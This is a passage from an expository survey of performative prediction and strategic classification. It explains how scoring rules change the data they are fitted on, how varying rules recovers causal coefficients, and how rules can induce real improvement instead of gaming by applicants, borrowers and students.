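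The optimal rule can have larger weights than the stable one. *Performative Prediction* gives an example where a prediction partly fulfils itself. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The principal gains by giving the feature more weight because more extreme predictions make the outcome more predictable. The advice to use less of the data applies when a higher weight makes the data less informative, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

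It is easier to check whether a rule is stable than whether it is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a principal can publish a rule, refit once, and see whether the weights change. To confirm that the rule is optimal, the principal would have to know how agents would respond to every other rule. Much of the field has studied stable rules for this reason, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the error of such rules can be far from the lowest possible.

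*Performative Prediction* also gives a condition for refitting to converge, based on three quantities: how far the data move when the rule changes (L), how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss (β), and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum (γ). If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, each refit multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most ρ, so every starting point leads to the same stable rule. With ρ = 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to the stable rule by a factor of more than 1,000. Under slightly stronger conditions, the stable and optimal rules are also close when the data respond only weakly to the rule.

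These conditions rule out sudden jumps in the data. If people act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, a small change in the rule can change the data greatly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a case, in which the refitted weight alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable rule exists, although the optimal weight is ½.

When ρ is above 1, finding a stable rule can be hard by any method. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that, even for ρ only slightly above 1, the problem is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast algorithm is known. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the rule. The result concerns the worst case as the number of weights grows. A principal with one or two features can still find the fixed point by calculation, as in the example with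 Var(w) = 6.25, or by moving halfway at each step.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by letting the principal choose at random among several rules. A mixture of rules is stable if no single rule would have a lower average error on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that a principal can find an approximately stable mixture however agents respond, provided the loss is convex. The number of rules the principal must try grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only logarithmically with the desired precision. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the rules in their mixture is also stable.

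They count the rules tried because publishing a rule can be much harder than collecting data. A university that sets its admissions rule once a year would need 20 years to try 20 rules. The guarantee covers only stability, so the mixture may still be much less accurate than the best committed rule.

### Making refitting safer

A principal can also make refitting converge through regularisation, which penalises large weights. Statisticians usually regularise to avoid fitting noise in a small sample. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that regularisation can also control a model's influence on its own data. In the paper's main setting, the expected outcome is αf* + βf, where f* is a signal that the model does not affect and f is the model's current prediction. With a penalty of δ, each refit gives a new prediction of (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ), so repeated refitting converges whenever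 |β| < 1 + δ.

For example, a video platform may promote the videos it expects people to watch longest, which makes people watch them longer. If β = 2, refitting without a penalty sends predictions towards infinity. With δ = 4, they settle at a third of αf*, so the videos are ranked correctly even though the predicted watch times are wrong. The platform can also calculate β from the size of the changes over two successive refits, and then calculate the signal without waiting for convergence.

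Anagnostides and colleagues caution that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may remove the equilibria of interest. Hardt's model does not cover the gaming example at the start of this section either, because publishing a weight there changes how much the expected baseline rises with each point of the feature. But a penalty still helps in that example. Adding 0.35θ² to the squared error that the regression minimises gives a slope of 1/(1.35 + θ²), and refitting then converges to 0.59, the best weight to commit to. The principal can therefore commit to a procedure instead of a number, although it will be tempted to drop the penalty after each round.

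To choose the right penalty or weight, the principal needs to know how agents' responses vary. In the one-feature model, the variance of the observed feature at weight θ is Var(b) + 2θC + θ²Var(w), where C is the covariance of b and w. Measuring this variance at three different weights is enough to find Var(b), C and Var(w). For example, if the variance is 1 with no rule (θ = 0), 1.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 2 at a weight of 1, then C must be 0 and Var(w) must be 1. This assumes that the three groups of agents are otherwise alike.

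*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) extends this approach to several features. It publishes a few randomly chosen classifiers, uses people's responses to estimate the costs of changing each feature and combination of features, and then looks for the classifier with the smallest error after people respond. The calculation assumes a linear benefit and a quadratic cost, so its results depend on people behaving as that model predicts. A field experiment in Kenya, described later, tested a rule designed this way.

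### Secrecy and added noise

An organisation could instead hide its rule to prevent gaming, which Shavit and colleagues call the standard reason for keeping models secret. Secrecy can work if it weakens everyone's response in the same proportion. In the first example, suppose agents respond as if the weight were half its real value. The best weight is then 0.77 and the error falls to 0.14, about half the 0.289 with the best published rule. But if the rule leaks and agents respond to it fully, the error at that weight rises to 0.41.

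Secrecy can also create errors that a published rule would not. Suppose every agent has w = 1. Under a published weight of 1, everyone's feature rises by the same amount, and the principal can correct for it exactly. Under a secret rule, agents have to guess the weight. If their guesses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to their baselines, the principal's error is at least 0.20. Ball describes both possibilities and concludes that the effect of secrecy on accuracy is unclear in general.

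The harmful case may be common, because in the model of Bechavod and colleagues, where people learn a rule from their peers, a hidden rule can produce unequal gaming even among people equally able to game. A principal considering secrecy would therefore need to know how much people's beliefs about the rule vary, which may be as hard to find out as how much their abilities vary.

Adding noise to a linear score usually makes it less accurate. An agent who cares only about the expected score responds to the average weight, so randomising the weights does not reduce gaming. If the principal in the first example tosses a coin to choose between weights of 0.39 and 0.79, agents respond as they would to 0.59, but the error rises from 0.289 to 0.343. Ball proves that the best linear score for his intermediary is also not random.

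Adding noise to the feature itself does reduce the weight that a principal without commitment will use. Noise with a variance of 0.35 lowers the fixed point from 0.68 to 0.59, as the penalty did. But the error rises to 0.41, because the noise removes information about the agents as well as discouraging them from gaming.

Noise may be more useful if agents dislike risk, since an uncertain reward then discourages effort. It can also help when the principal must accept or reject people. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg (2019) in which random decisions improved accuracy and reduced the cost of manipulation.

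## Recovering the true coefficients by varying the rule

When background affects both the features and the outcome, collecting more data under the same rule does not remove the bias in OLS estimates of the true coefficients θ*. Harris and colleagues showed that one can recover θ* from data collected under different rules, because changing the rule changes agents' features but not their backgrounds.

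### The rule as an instrument

Suppose a university tells a random half of its applicants that a test will have a large weight, and the rest that it will have a small one. The two halves start out alike on average. The first half prepares more and gets higher marks. If it later gets higher college grades as well, the extra marks must be the reason, since nothing else differs systematically between the halves. Economists call a variable that shifts the features in this way an instrument. It has to meet three conditions.

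Varying the rule can recover the true coefficients only if the rule changes the features. In the model x = b + Gθ, it does whenever agents can change their features. A principal can check this directly by comparing average features under different rules.

The rule must affect the outcome only through the features. This is plausible in admissions, where the weight on a test should not affect an applicant's college grades except through the preparation it prompts. It is less plausible in lending if the score sets the interest rate. Changing the weights then changes what borrowers pay even if their features stay the same, and a higher rate can itself cause them to default.

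The rule must also be independent of agents' types. A principal can usually ensure this by drawing the weights at random, for example by adding small random changes to a rule it already considers reasonable. Harris and colleagues note that the principal can also use old records from a period when the rule varied, but it then has to argue that the changes were unrelated to who was applying at the time.

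### Two-stage least squares by hand

The standard way to use an instrument is two-stage least squares. Harris and colleagues carry it out in three steps:

1. Regress the features on the announced weights. The slopes estimate the average response matrix G, and the intercepts estimate the average baselines.
2. Regress the outcomes on the announced weights. The slopes estimate the average G multiplied by θ*.
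3. Divide the second set of slopes by the first. With several features, this means multiplying by the inverse of the estimated matrix.

The earlier two-group example, in which the true coefficient is 0.5, shows how this works. The advantaged half of the applicants have an average baseline of 1, w = 2 and o = 1. The other half have an average baseline of 0, w = 1 and o = 0. The university randomly assigns each applicant a weight of 0.5 or 1.5.

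| Announced weight | Average feature | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.875 |
| Difference | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The ratio of the differences is 0.75/1.50 = 0.5, the true coefficient, while OLS on the same applicants gives 0.69. Background adds 0.5 to the average outcome under both rules, so it cancels when the university subtracts one average from the other. The university does not need to know which applicants are advantaged. It also learns that the average w is 1.5 and the average baseline is 0.5, neither of which it can see in any applicant's file.

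With several features, the principal cannot find each coefficient by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in that feature, because changing one weight can move other features too. In the classroom example, the response matrix had 13 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, so adding 0.1 to the test's weight raises the test mark by 1.3 and the homework mark by 0.4. Suppose only the homework mark affects the outcome, with a true coefficient of 1. The outcome then rises by 0.4, and dividing this by 1.3 would wrongly give the test a coefficient of 0.31.

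Adding 0.1 to the homework's weight instead raises the test mark by 0.4, the homework mark by 1.3 and the outcome by 1.3. The two comparisons give the equations 1.3θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ = 0.4 and 0.4θ₁ + 1.3θ₂ = 1.3, whose only solution is θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. The principal needs at least one more rule than there are features, and the weights have to vary separately, because raising and lowering them all together would give only one equation.

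### When the ratio is wrong

The method fails if the principal sets its rule in response to who applies. Suppose the university in the two-group example admits students on a rolling basis. Three quarters of its early applicants are advantaged, and it uses the weight of 1.5 for everyone who applies early. A quarter of its late applicants are advantaged, and it uses the weight of 0.5 for everyone who applies late. The average features are now 3.375 and 0.875, and the average outcomes are 2.4375 and 0.6875. The difference in outcomes divided by the difference in features is 0.70, which is no better than the OLS estimate.

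A university that refits its rule every year also responds to its applicants, but this causes no bias if each year's applicants are unrelated to those of earlier years. It does if, for example, applicants become wealthier over time while refitting raises the weight.

Random weights do not remove the bias if people choose where to apply after reading the rule, because a large weight on the test may attract those who can afford coaching. A similar bias can arise if the university sees college grades only for students it admits, since different rules may admit different kinds of students.

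Agents may also fail to notice that the rule varies. Harris and colleagues assume that agents know their rule fully and respond rationally, and say a principal should verify this before relying on the estimates. The ratio of the differences holds under weaker assumptions. If a random third of the applicants notice their weight and the rest ignore it, the difference in features falls to 0.50 and the difference in outcomes to 0.25. If only the advantaged applicants notice, the differences are 1.0 and 0.5. The ratio is 0.5 in both cases, although a smaller response makes it less precise. If no one notices, both differences are zero apart from chance, and the ratio is meaningless.

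This tolerance requires that a one-point increase in the feature raise everyone's outcome by the same amount. If it instead raises an advantaged applicant's outcome by 0.3 and a disadvantaged applicant's by 0.6, the average effect is 0.45, but the ratio is 0.4, because advantaged applicants change the feature twice as much and so get more weight.

The method fails more seriously when effort changes hidden causes of the outcome. Shavit and colleagues allow for this in their model, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is then no longer a valid instrument. In one of Shavit and colleagues' insurance examples, learning to ride a motorcycle makes customers better at anticipating other riders, which makes them safer by 1 unit. It also makes them more reckless, a hidden change that makes them less safe by 2. A motorcycle licence has a true coefficient of 1, but an insurer that varied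 the licence's weight in its rule would find that safety fell by 1 for each new licence, and would estimate the coefficient as −1.

No amount of data can correct this if the hidden cause always moves with the feature. Harris and colleagues give the example of a visible feature x and a hidden one h that are always equal. The outcomes are the same whether both have a coefficient of 1, or x has a coefficient of 2 and h has a coefficient of 0. The insurer's −1 is still a correct estimate of how rewarding licences affects safety, and the insurer needs that estimate if its goal is to improve outcomes.

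### How far to vary the rule

Harris and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the principal draws each weight independently at random. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the distance between the estimate and θ* is at most

√(m log(1/δ)) / (σ_θ² √T),

with probability 1 − δ. Here m is the number of features, T is the number of agents and σ_θ² is the variance of each weight. Four times as many agents halve the bound, and so does doubling the variance. The constants depend on how agents respond. The bound is worse if there is some combination of features that they hardly change, and it applies only once there are enough agents to average out differences in their baselines and abilities.

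The bound exaggerates the cost of small variations. It implies that making the spread of the weights ten times narrower would require 10,000 times as many agents for the same precision. In the two-group example, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

(standard deviation of o) / (average w × standard deviation of the weights × √T),

so the university would need only 100 times as many. The difference arises because the proof uses the largest size a weight can have, whereas the actual error depends on how far the weights depart from their average.

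With weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 0.02. With weights of 0.95 and 1.05, the university would need 100,000 applicants to match this. With only 1,000, the difference in average features would be 0.15 and its standard error 0.09. The university would sometimes divide by a number close to zero, so its estimate could be far too high or far too low.

Larger variations in the rule reduce accuracy while they last, as the coin toss between two weights did in the previous section. A principal can accept this loss to learn θ*, and stop varying the rule once the estimate is precise enough.

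### The SAT and college grades experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on the partly simulated admissions data mentioned earlier, which they based on student records from the Educational Testing Service. The two groups of applicants differed as follows:

| | Disadvantaged | Advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Average baseline SAT score | 800 | 1,000 |
| Average baseline high-school grades | 1.8 | 2.2 |
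| Average of o, in college grade points | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Advantaged applicants could also raise their features with less effort. The true effect was 0.5 for high-school grades and zero for the SAT. In each of 5,000 rounds, one applicant arrived, received a randomly drawn rule and responded to it. Harris and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times and averaged the results.

The error in the OLS estimate stayed at about 0.05 grade points per 100 SAT points, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to zero. The instrumental-variable estimate's error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√T, as the theory predicts.

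The rules in this test varied far more than any university's could. The weight on the SAT had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 46 per cent of applicants faced a rule that lowered their score for each extra SAT point. The weight on high-school grades was negative for about 31 per cent. The experiment confirms that the method works with very large variations, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with 5,000 applicants if a university made only slight changes to a reasonable rule.

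The applicants also responded exactly as the formula predicts. As a check on realism, Harris and colleagues report that the disadvantaged group gained an average of 36 SAT points and the advantaged group 91, while real students gain an average of 46 between first and second attempts.

### Choosing rules that make the data more informative

If background is not a problem, the principal can use OLS and choose rules that give it better data. Shavit and colleagues propose this for the case where the principal sees every feature that affects the outcome. The aim is to find a rule that leads agents to separate features that usually move together. Their procedure is to:

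1. announce no rule, and measure how the baseline features vary
2. reward each feature in turn, and measure how far agents move all the features, which gives G
3. calculate which rule would produce the most informative data
4. announce that rule, collect new data and run OLS.

The calculation finds the rule that maximizes the variation in whichever combination of features varies least. When the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is at most d/(nκ), where κ is the variation in that combination, d is the number of features and n is the number of agents. Doubling κ therefore halves this bound, as doubling the number of agents would.

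The last step seems to need a correction. In this model, every agent who responds makes the same change, so if everyone responds to a single rule, the differences between agents stay the same. In the earlier example, grades and the make of the parents' car had always been equal. If the university's rule leads every applicant to raise the car feature by 2, the two features will always differ by 2, and a regression that also fits an intercept still cannot separate them. The university can separate them by pooling these applicants with those who faced no rule. This should not require extra rounds, since the procedure already collects data under several rules.

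When OLS is valid, it is more precise than the instrument because it uses all the variation in the features. In the two-group example, the instrument uses only the 21 per cent of the feature's variance that comes from the average applicant's response to the change in weight. If background did not matter, OLS would match the instrument's precision with about a fifth as many applicants.

### Learning from logged decisions

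A principal may have years of records from past rules that it cannot run again. Yu and colleagues show how to use such records to choose a new policy, including when the principal decides in several stages. At each stage, the principal sees the current situation and acts, an agent responds, and the principal then sees the manipulated features and receives a reward. For example, a hiring manager might interview the same candidate several times, testing a different skill each time.

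Their algorithm, pessimistic policy learning with algorithmic instruments (PLAN), uses the principal's past actions, and the situations in which it took them, as instruments. It keeps every reward function whose predictions match the recorded rewards on average for each combination of situation and action. The predictions need not match for each value of the manipulated features, because background distorts the relationship between those features and the reward. When decisions have several stages, PLAN applies the same method to how one situation leads to the next.

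PLAN then finds the lowest reward each possible policy could earn under any of the functions it has kept, and picks the policy whose lowest reward is highest. Suppose the records are consistent with a reward of 0.6 to 0.7 for one policy and 0.3 to 1.0 for another. PLAN picks the first, since it guarantees at least 0.6. This protects the principal from choosing a policy that looks good only because the records contain few cases like it.

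Yu and colleagues prove that, with linear functions, the gap between the expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks roughly as √(d/K), where K is the number of recorded sequences of decisions and d is the larger of the number of features and the number of instruments. With 100 times as many records, the gap is about a tenth as large. The records need to cover only the situations that the best policy would lead to. Too little variation is a problem here too, because the gap is larger if past actions hardly changed the features.

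The guarantee also requires each agent's type to be independent of current and earlier situations and actions. An interviewer who sets harder questions for candidates who seem weak would violate this if the candidates' weakness also affected their job performance. PLAN also assumes that the principal already knows how types are distributed in the population it wants to serve and how those agents would respond, which the logged data do not show.

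### Evaluating a rule before using it

Predicting responses to a new rule is also the main difficulty in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one rule would perform using data collected under another. Standard methods assume that people's features would be the same under both rules. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a different way of disclosing the rule.

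In this scheme, a bank does not publish its rule. It records a customer's original features when the customer first applies. If it refuses the loan, it suggests several changes and gives the probability of approval after each. The customer can then make one of these changes and reapply. The bank therefore sees the features before and after the customer responds, whereas a bank that publishes its rule sees only the features afterward.

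Each choice narrows down the customer's cost of changing. Suppose a customer has a 0.2 chance of approval, which would rise to 0.5 if they paid off one debt and to 0.8 if they paid off three. If each debt costs the customer α, measured in the same units as the chance of approval, then paying off one is the best choice only when α is between 0.15 and 0.3. A customer with a lower α would pay off three debts, and one with a higher α would pay off none. By combining many such ranges, the bank can estimate how α varies between customers and predict their responses to a new rule.

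Vo and colleagues then combine two estimates of the new rule's value, one from a model of outcomes and one from reweighting the old cases to resemble those the new rule would produce. If the predicted responses are right, the combined estimate converges on the true value when either the outcome model is correct or the old rule could have produced every case the new one would.

They tested this on synthetic data and on the German Credit dataset, which they expanded from 1,000 records to about 200,000 artificial ones with simulated responses and profits. The estimates converged only when the model of customers' costs was correct. In another test, 1,000 agents sometimes made changes the bank had not suggested. The resulting error shrank as the sample grew, but these agents' share of the sample shrank too, because their number stayed at 1,000. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would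 work if a fixed share of customers behaved this way.

Their method recovers baselines, which is a different problem from the one the instrument solves. It assumes that whatever else affects the outcome is unrelated to the features, which is untrue when background affects both. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the estimated costs might help correct for it. Customers might also discuss the bank's suggestions with friends and change their features before they first apply, so the bank would no longer see their real baselines.

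*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) evaluates rules for a programme whose benefits people cannot change by gaming. In its example, applicants to a subsidised credit-building scheme can improve their credit records without changing how much the scheme would help them. Gaming therefore changes a rule's value by the scheme's total effect on people who would otherwise be ineligible but can game their way in. If ten people get in this way, and the scheme helps four by 2 each and harms six by 3 each, the total falls by 10.

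To use this result, the agency must know how far people can raise their scores. If someone who starts 0.3 points below the threshold gets in and someone 0.4 below does not, the limit lies between these values. Bong warns that such a limit holds only for the rule that produced the data. With quadratic costs, doubling all the weights would double the limit. In his simulations, successes and failures also overlapped when people's responses were partly random, so no single limit fitted the data.

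Even an approximate limit can help. When Bong's simulated agency ignored gaming, it lost 0.128 in benefit per person compared with the ideal allocation. Using the middle of the estimated range reduced the loss to 0.012. Using the upper end gave a loss of 0.016 because the agency excluded more people who would have benefited, but it cut the harm from unsuitable admissions by 90 per cent.

### Waiting for outcomes and scoring people differently

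θ* can't be estimated until the outcomes arrive, so Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods for outcomes such as short-term creditworthiness, not long-term professional success. If a university tried one rule a year, their procedure would take seven years for five features, plus the wait for the last group's college grades. The university could save most of that time by giving different rules to different applicants in the same year. Shavit and colleagues also assume that new agents arrive in every round, and say that agents who keep returning may require other techniques.

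Giving people different rules at the same time may be unfair. The applicant in the first admissions example, with marks of 70 and 60, scored 66. With the two weights reversed, the same applicant would score 64. If the university admits those with at least 65, whether this person gets in depends on the random draw. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair in some settings, and suggest limiting the variation to what is acceptable there. But the smaller the variation, the more applicants the university has to score this way to recover the true coefficients.

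The university could not avoid the problem by announcing different weights but scoring everyone by the same ones. This would deceive applicants, and those who found out would stop responding to the announcements.

In a simulation with three groups, Bong found that setting a separate eligibility threshold for each group reduced the loss to 0.001, compared with 0.012 for the best common threshold. But he notes that the law may not allow thresholds that differ by group. Assigning rules at random at least gives every applicant the same chance of each rule.

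A university could instead use one rule for everyone and change it each year, so that applicants who compete with one another face the same weights. But differences between years, such as a recession or a harder test, would affect the comparison between rules. Ten years of admissions would also give the university only ten draws of the rule, however many people applied.

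## Choosing a rule that improves real outcomes

A teacher who wants the class to learn as much as possible can judge a grading rule by how much it raises the real outcome. In the linear model, this increase is θ*ᵀGθ. Doubling every weight doubles the increase, so there is no best rule unless the weights are limited. Shavit and colleagues limit them by fixing the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, at 1.

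### Why features that are easy to move get more weight

The outcome rises by the sum of each weight times the matching entry of Gθ*, so when the principal adds 1 to a feature's weight, the outcome rises by that feature's entry. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one that points in the direction of Gθ* raises the outcome most.

Suppose G = diag(1, 4) and θ* = (0.8, 0.2). The first feature affects the outcome four times as much as the second, but agents move the second four times as far for the same weight. Then Gθ* = (0.8, 0.8), so the best rule weights the two features equally.

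| Rule of length 1 | Weights | Rise in outcome | Effort cost | Outcome minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along Gθ* | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.13 | 1.25 | −0.12 |
| Along θ* | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Equal weights raise the outcome by an extra 0.16, but agents put in an extra 0.66 of effort. When effort counts against the improvement, the best rule is θ*, as an earlier section showed. For a given amount of effort, no rule improves the outcome more than a multiple of θ*. If the principal shrank the equal weights until agents also put in 0.59 of effort, the outcome would rise by only 0.78. Among rules of the same length, the one along Gθ* raises the outcome most because it makes agents work harder.

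The length of a rule also depends on the units of the features. If the principal measured the second feature in units twice as large, the best rule of length 1 would lie along θ*. A principal should therefore have a practical reason for the limit it sets. A school's weights, for example, might have to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The best rule then puts all the weight on the feature with the largest entry in Gθ*. In the example the entries are equal, so every split raises the outcome by 0.8. If the second true coefficient were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the best rule would put all the weight on the second feature.

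### What past data cannot show

The principal needs to know Gθ* to use this result. Miller and colleagues proved that finding a rule that induces improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Their example of a software company, whose records link skill to open-source contributions, shows why. Suppose that no hidden factor causes both, and that we have a method for finding such rules. Given the records and how hard each feature is to change, the method either returns a rule that raises the outcome or indicates that none exists.

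The company could give this method an invented problem in which skill is the outcome, people can change their contributions without effort, and changing anything else is too hard to be worthwhile. If the method returned a rule, contributing would have to build skill. If it reported failure, skill would have to lead people to contribute. Each such problem settles the direction of one link, so the company could use the method to settle every link in the data, which is generally impossible from past data alone.

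The proof requires only a rule that brings some improvement, which is easier to find than the best one. But it assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. This assumption fails if, for example, a feature multiplies the outcome by a random number that averages zero, so raising the feature makes outcomes more extreme but no better on average.

The same difficulty affects models in which only real improvement takes effort, an assumption that Miller and colleagues find in several earlier papers. Writing down the cost function for such a model requires causal knowledge, because anyone who had the function could check whether raising or lowering each feature takes effort, and so learn which features affect the outcome and in which direction.

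Rewarding a feature that does not cause the outcome can still improve the outcome, as in the earlier restaurant example, so dropping every such feature does not solve the problem. Suppose a restaurant guide scores the cooking and the number of online reviews. Only the cooking affects the outcome, so θ* = (1, 0), and G has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. A rule that counts only reviews then raises the outcome by 0.5. The best rule of length 1 gives reviews 40 per cent of the weight it gives cooking, and raises the outcome by 1.35, compared with 1.25 for cooking alone. If seeking reviews instead took time away from cooking, changing the 0.5 to −0.5, the reviews-only rule would make the food worse.

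### Trying one feature at a time

The proof concerns data that the principal merely observes, but each new rule is an experiment, as Shavit and colleagues point out. Miller and colleagues had already noted that active intervention can reveal the direction of a causal link, and they say that their results are not hardness results as such.

The procedure that Shavit and colleagues propose has four steps:

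1. Announce a rule with no weight on any feature, and measure the average outcome.
2. For each feature, announce a rule with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others, and measure the average outcome again.
3. Subtract the first average from each of the others. The differences estimate the entries of Gθ*.
4. Use the differences as weights, scaled to the chosen length.

In the opening example, the average outcome might be 3.0 with no rule and 3.8 under each single-feature rule. Both differences are 0.8, so the principal announces equal weights.

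The method uses only outcomes. The principal doesn't need to separate G from θ*, as it must when it uses the rule as an instrument, and the average outcomes already include any effect through hidden features. With five features, the principal needs six rules, which it can try on different groups at the same time. It can also start from its existing rule and add 1 to each weight in turn.

Small errors in the estimated differences matter little. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, testing each rule on 200 people gives each difference a standard error of 0.1. If the estimates were 0.9 and 0.7, the resulting rule would still raise the outcome by 1.12, compared with the best possible 1.13.

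### Car insurance and the conflict of goals

The earlier examples of minivans, new cars and motorcycle licences all come from one case. Shavit and colleagues built it to show that the best rule can differ depending on whether the goal is to predict outcomes, recover the true coefficients or improve outcomes. An insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. A licence makes a customer 1 unit safer, as does each unit of defensive driving, and the other two features have no effect. Customers can buy a new car, which makes them drive 2 units more defensively, or learn to ride a motorcycle, which makes them drive 2 units less defensively.

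A weight of θ₁ on car ownership leads customers to buy θ₁ units of car, which adds 2θ₁ to safety. A weight of θ₃ on the licence leads to θ₃ units of riding lessons, each of which lowers safety by 1 overall. The total change is 2θ₁ − θ₃, so the rule of length 1 that improves safety most rewards car owners and penalises licence holders, although car ownership has a true coefficient of zero and the licence has a positive one.

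For prediction, Shavit and colleagues favour the minivan because it correlates with defensive driving. Their argument is verbal, so the numerical example here treats the features as continuous, each with a variance of 1. It assumes that minivans have a correlation of 0.5 with defensive driving, the other features are unrelated, half of the customers respond to the rule, and the insurer adjusts its intercept. The squared errors below leave out noise that no rule could remove.

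| Goal | Car | Minivan | Licence | Squared error | Change in safety of those who respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.04 | −0.16 |
| True coefficients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Improvement | 0.89 | 0 | −0.45 | 4.28 | +2.24 |
| None (ignore all features) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The most accurate rule uses all three features, so the goals don't divide the features between them as neatly as the verbal version suggests. The goals still conflict severely, because the rule that improves safety most has four times the error of the most accurate one. A published rule that uses the true coefficients predicts no better than one that ignores every feature, and it makes the customers who respond to it less safe.

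If the insurer could see every feature, θ* would meet the goals of accurate prediction and recovering the coefficients. Shavit and colleagues remark that it would also meet the goal of improving outcomes, but by their own formula, θ* gives the greatest improvement of any rule of the same length only when Gθ* points in the same direction as θ*, which it did not in the opening example.

A principal who wants both accuracy and improvement can optimize a weighted sum of the two. The search described earlier for an accurate rule also works for this sum, under the same condition, because improvement is linear in the rule's weights and so adding it doesn't change the shape of the problem. A lender could use this method to trade some accuracy for a higher repayment rate.

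### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a principal who has less to learn. The principal is a teacher who already knows that studying is good and cheating is bad, and how much an hour of each adds to every mark. They ask whether any grading rule can make a student with a fixed number of hours choose to study.

Their test is how much time the student would need to get the same marks without studying. In their classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of two marks. If an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other, the student can replace an hour of studying with 40 minutes of each. This takes 80 minutes, so studying can be the better choice. If cheating and copying add 5 points an hour instead, the replacement takes 24 minutes of each, or 48 in all. A student who switched from studying would then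 have 12 minutes left to raise the marks further, whatever weights the rule gives them.

The desired activity, here studying, cannot be the best choice if some combination of other activities gives the same marks in less time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove the converse: if no such combination exists, some linear rule makes the desired activity the best choice. Linear programming finds weights for the marks such that no activity adds more to the score per hour than the desired one. The result holds for any number of activities and features, including when extra effort brings diminishing returns.

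A principal that wants a mixture of activities has to check whether a rule can induce the whole mixture, not just each activity alone. In the classroom, a rule can induce either cheating or copying, but no rule can make a student do some of each, because an hour of each adds 3 to each mark and an hour and a half of studying does the same in less time. But if a rule can induce one mixture of a set of activities, adjusting the weights can induce any other mixture of them.

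Finding the best achievable mixture of activities can be much harder than checking a particular one. If the teacher accepts many activities but values some more than others, the problem is NP-hard in general. It can be solved quickly when only a few activities are acceptable, or when one rule can induce all the acceptable activities together.

The theorem also covers only one student, or a class of identical ones. Suppose one student is unusually good at cheating and gains 4.5 an hour from it, while another gains 4.5 an hour from copying, with everything else as before. The first studies only if the test counts for less than 44 per cent of the grade, and the second only if it counts for more than 56 per cent, so no single weighting gets both to study.

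The classroom example also shows that trying one feature at a time can miss a rule that works. The teacher would see students cheat when only the test counted and copy when only homework counted. Neither trial would produce any learning, so the teacher would conclude that grades cannot induce studying, yet equal weights would make every student study. The procedure relies on responses adding up across features, as they do under quadratic costs. When students have a fixed number of hours, the teacher would also have to try combinations of features.

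### Rules that run over several rounds

Harris and colleagues describe a repeated game in which a longer course can induce a student to study when a single round cannot. The teacher announces the weights for every round in advance, and the student has one unit of effort to spend in each. A unit of cheating adds 3 to one mark and a unit of copying adds 3 to the other, while a unit of studying adds only 1 to both. In a single round, studying cannot be the best way to raise the score, because a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying would together raise both marks by as much.

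Suppose there are three rounds, with equal weights in each, and the student keeps what they learn. A unit of studying in the first round adds 1 point to the grade in each of the three rounds, for a total of 3, while a unit of cheating adds 1.5 points in that round only. In the second round studying is worth 2 points, still more than 1.5. In the last round it is worth 1, so the student cheats. A longer course still ends with a round of cheating, but that round is a smaller share of the course.

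Harris and colleagues prove that an activity will always become worthwhile with enough later rounds if its benefits build up faster than those of the alternatives. The benefits of cheating can build up too, for instance if students collect old answers. Their model also assumes that any learning that survives the first round never fades. If only 30 per cent of a student's knowledge lasted from each round to the next, a unit of studying would never be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43 points, and the student would cheat however many tests followed.

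*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) includes this kind of fading. Agents move up or down through levels, and higher levels have higher cut-offs and rewards. An agent can pass a cut-off by improving its real skill or by gaming, which takes less effort. Only a fraction γ of skill lasts until the next round, and agents value a benefit in the next round β times as much as the same benefit now.

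A unit of improvement today therefore saves the agent γ units of effort in the next round. If improvement costs c per unit, its effective cost is (1 − βγ)c. When gaming costs less than this, no series of cut-offs can induce improvement. With β and γ both equal to 0.8, inducing improvement requires gaming to cost at least 36 per cent as much as improving, compared with at least 100 per cent in a single round.

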